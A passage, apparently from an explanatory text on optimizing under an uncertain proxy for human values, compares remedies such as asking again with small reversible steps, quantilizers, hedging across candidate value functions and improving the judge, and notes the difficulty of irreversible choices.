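| Stopping early | How wrong the proxy might be, or whether things are getting worse | Beforehand or on the way |
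| Improving the judge | The rates themselves, or what a better judge would say | Beforehand |

Asking again relies least on judgments about distant allocations, if the steps are small and reversible. A quantilizer relies on them about as little if it copies familiar plans, but only because it seldom reaches unfamiliar allocations. Hedging needs weaker views about the extremes than extrapolation does, because the analyst only has to accept that V₃ might be correct. Improving the judge relies most on judgments about distant allocations, unless the improvements only correct mistakes about facts and familiar choices.

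An optimizer can also combine these remedies. It could begin with changes that every candidate function favours, such as more of both goods, and use people's answers at each new allocation to rule out candidates. A rate of 0.35 at (30, 10), for example, would be strong evidence against a weighted sum. This approach doesn't help when the choice is a single irreversible step, such as letting a species die out or handing permanent control to an AI system. People can't ask again from the old allocation once it is gone, so they would have to hedge or decline to take the step.
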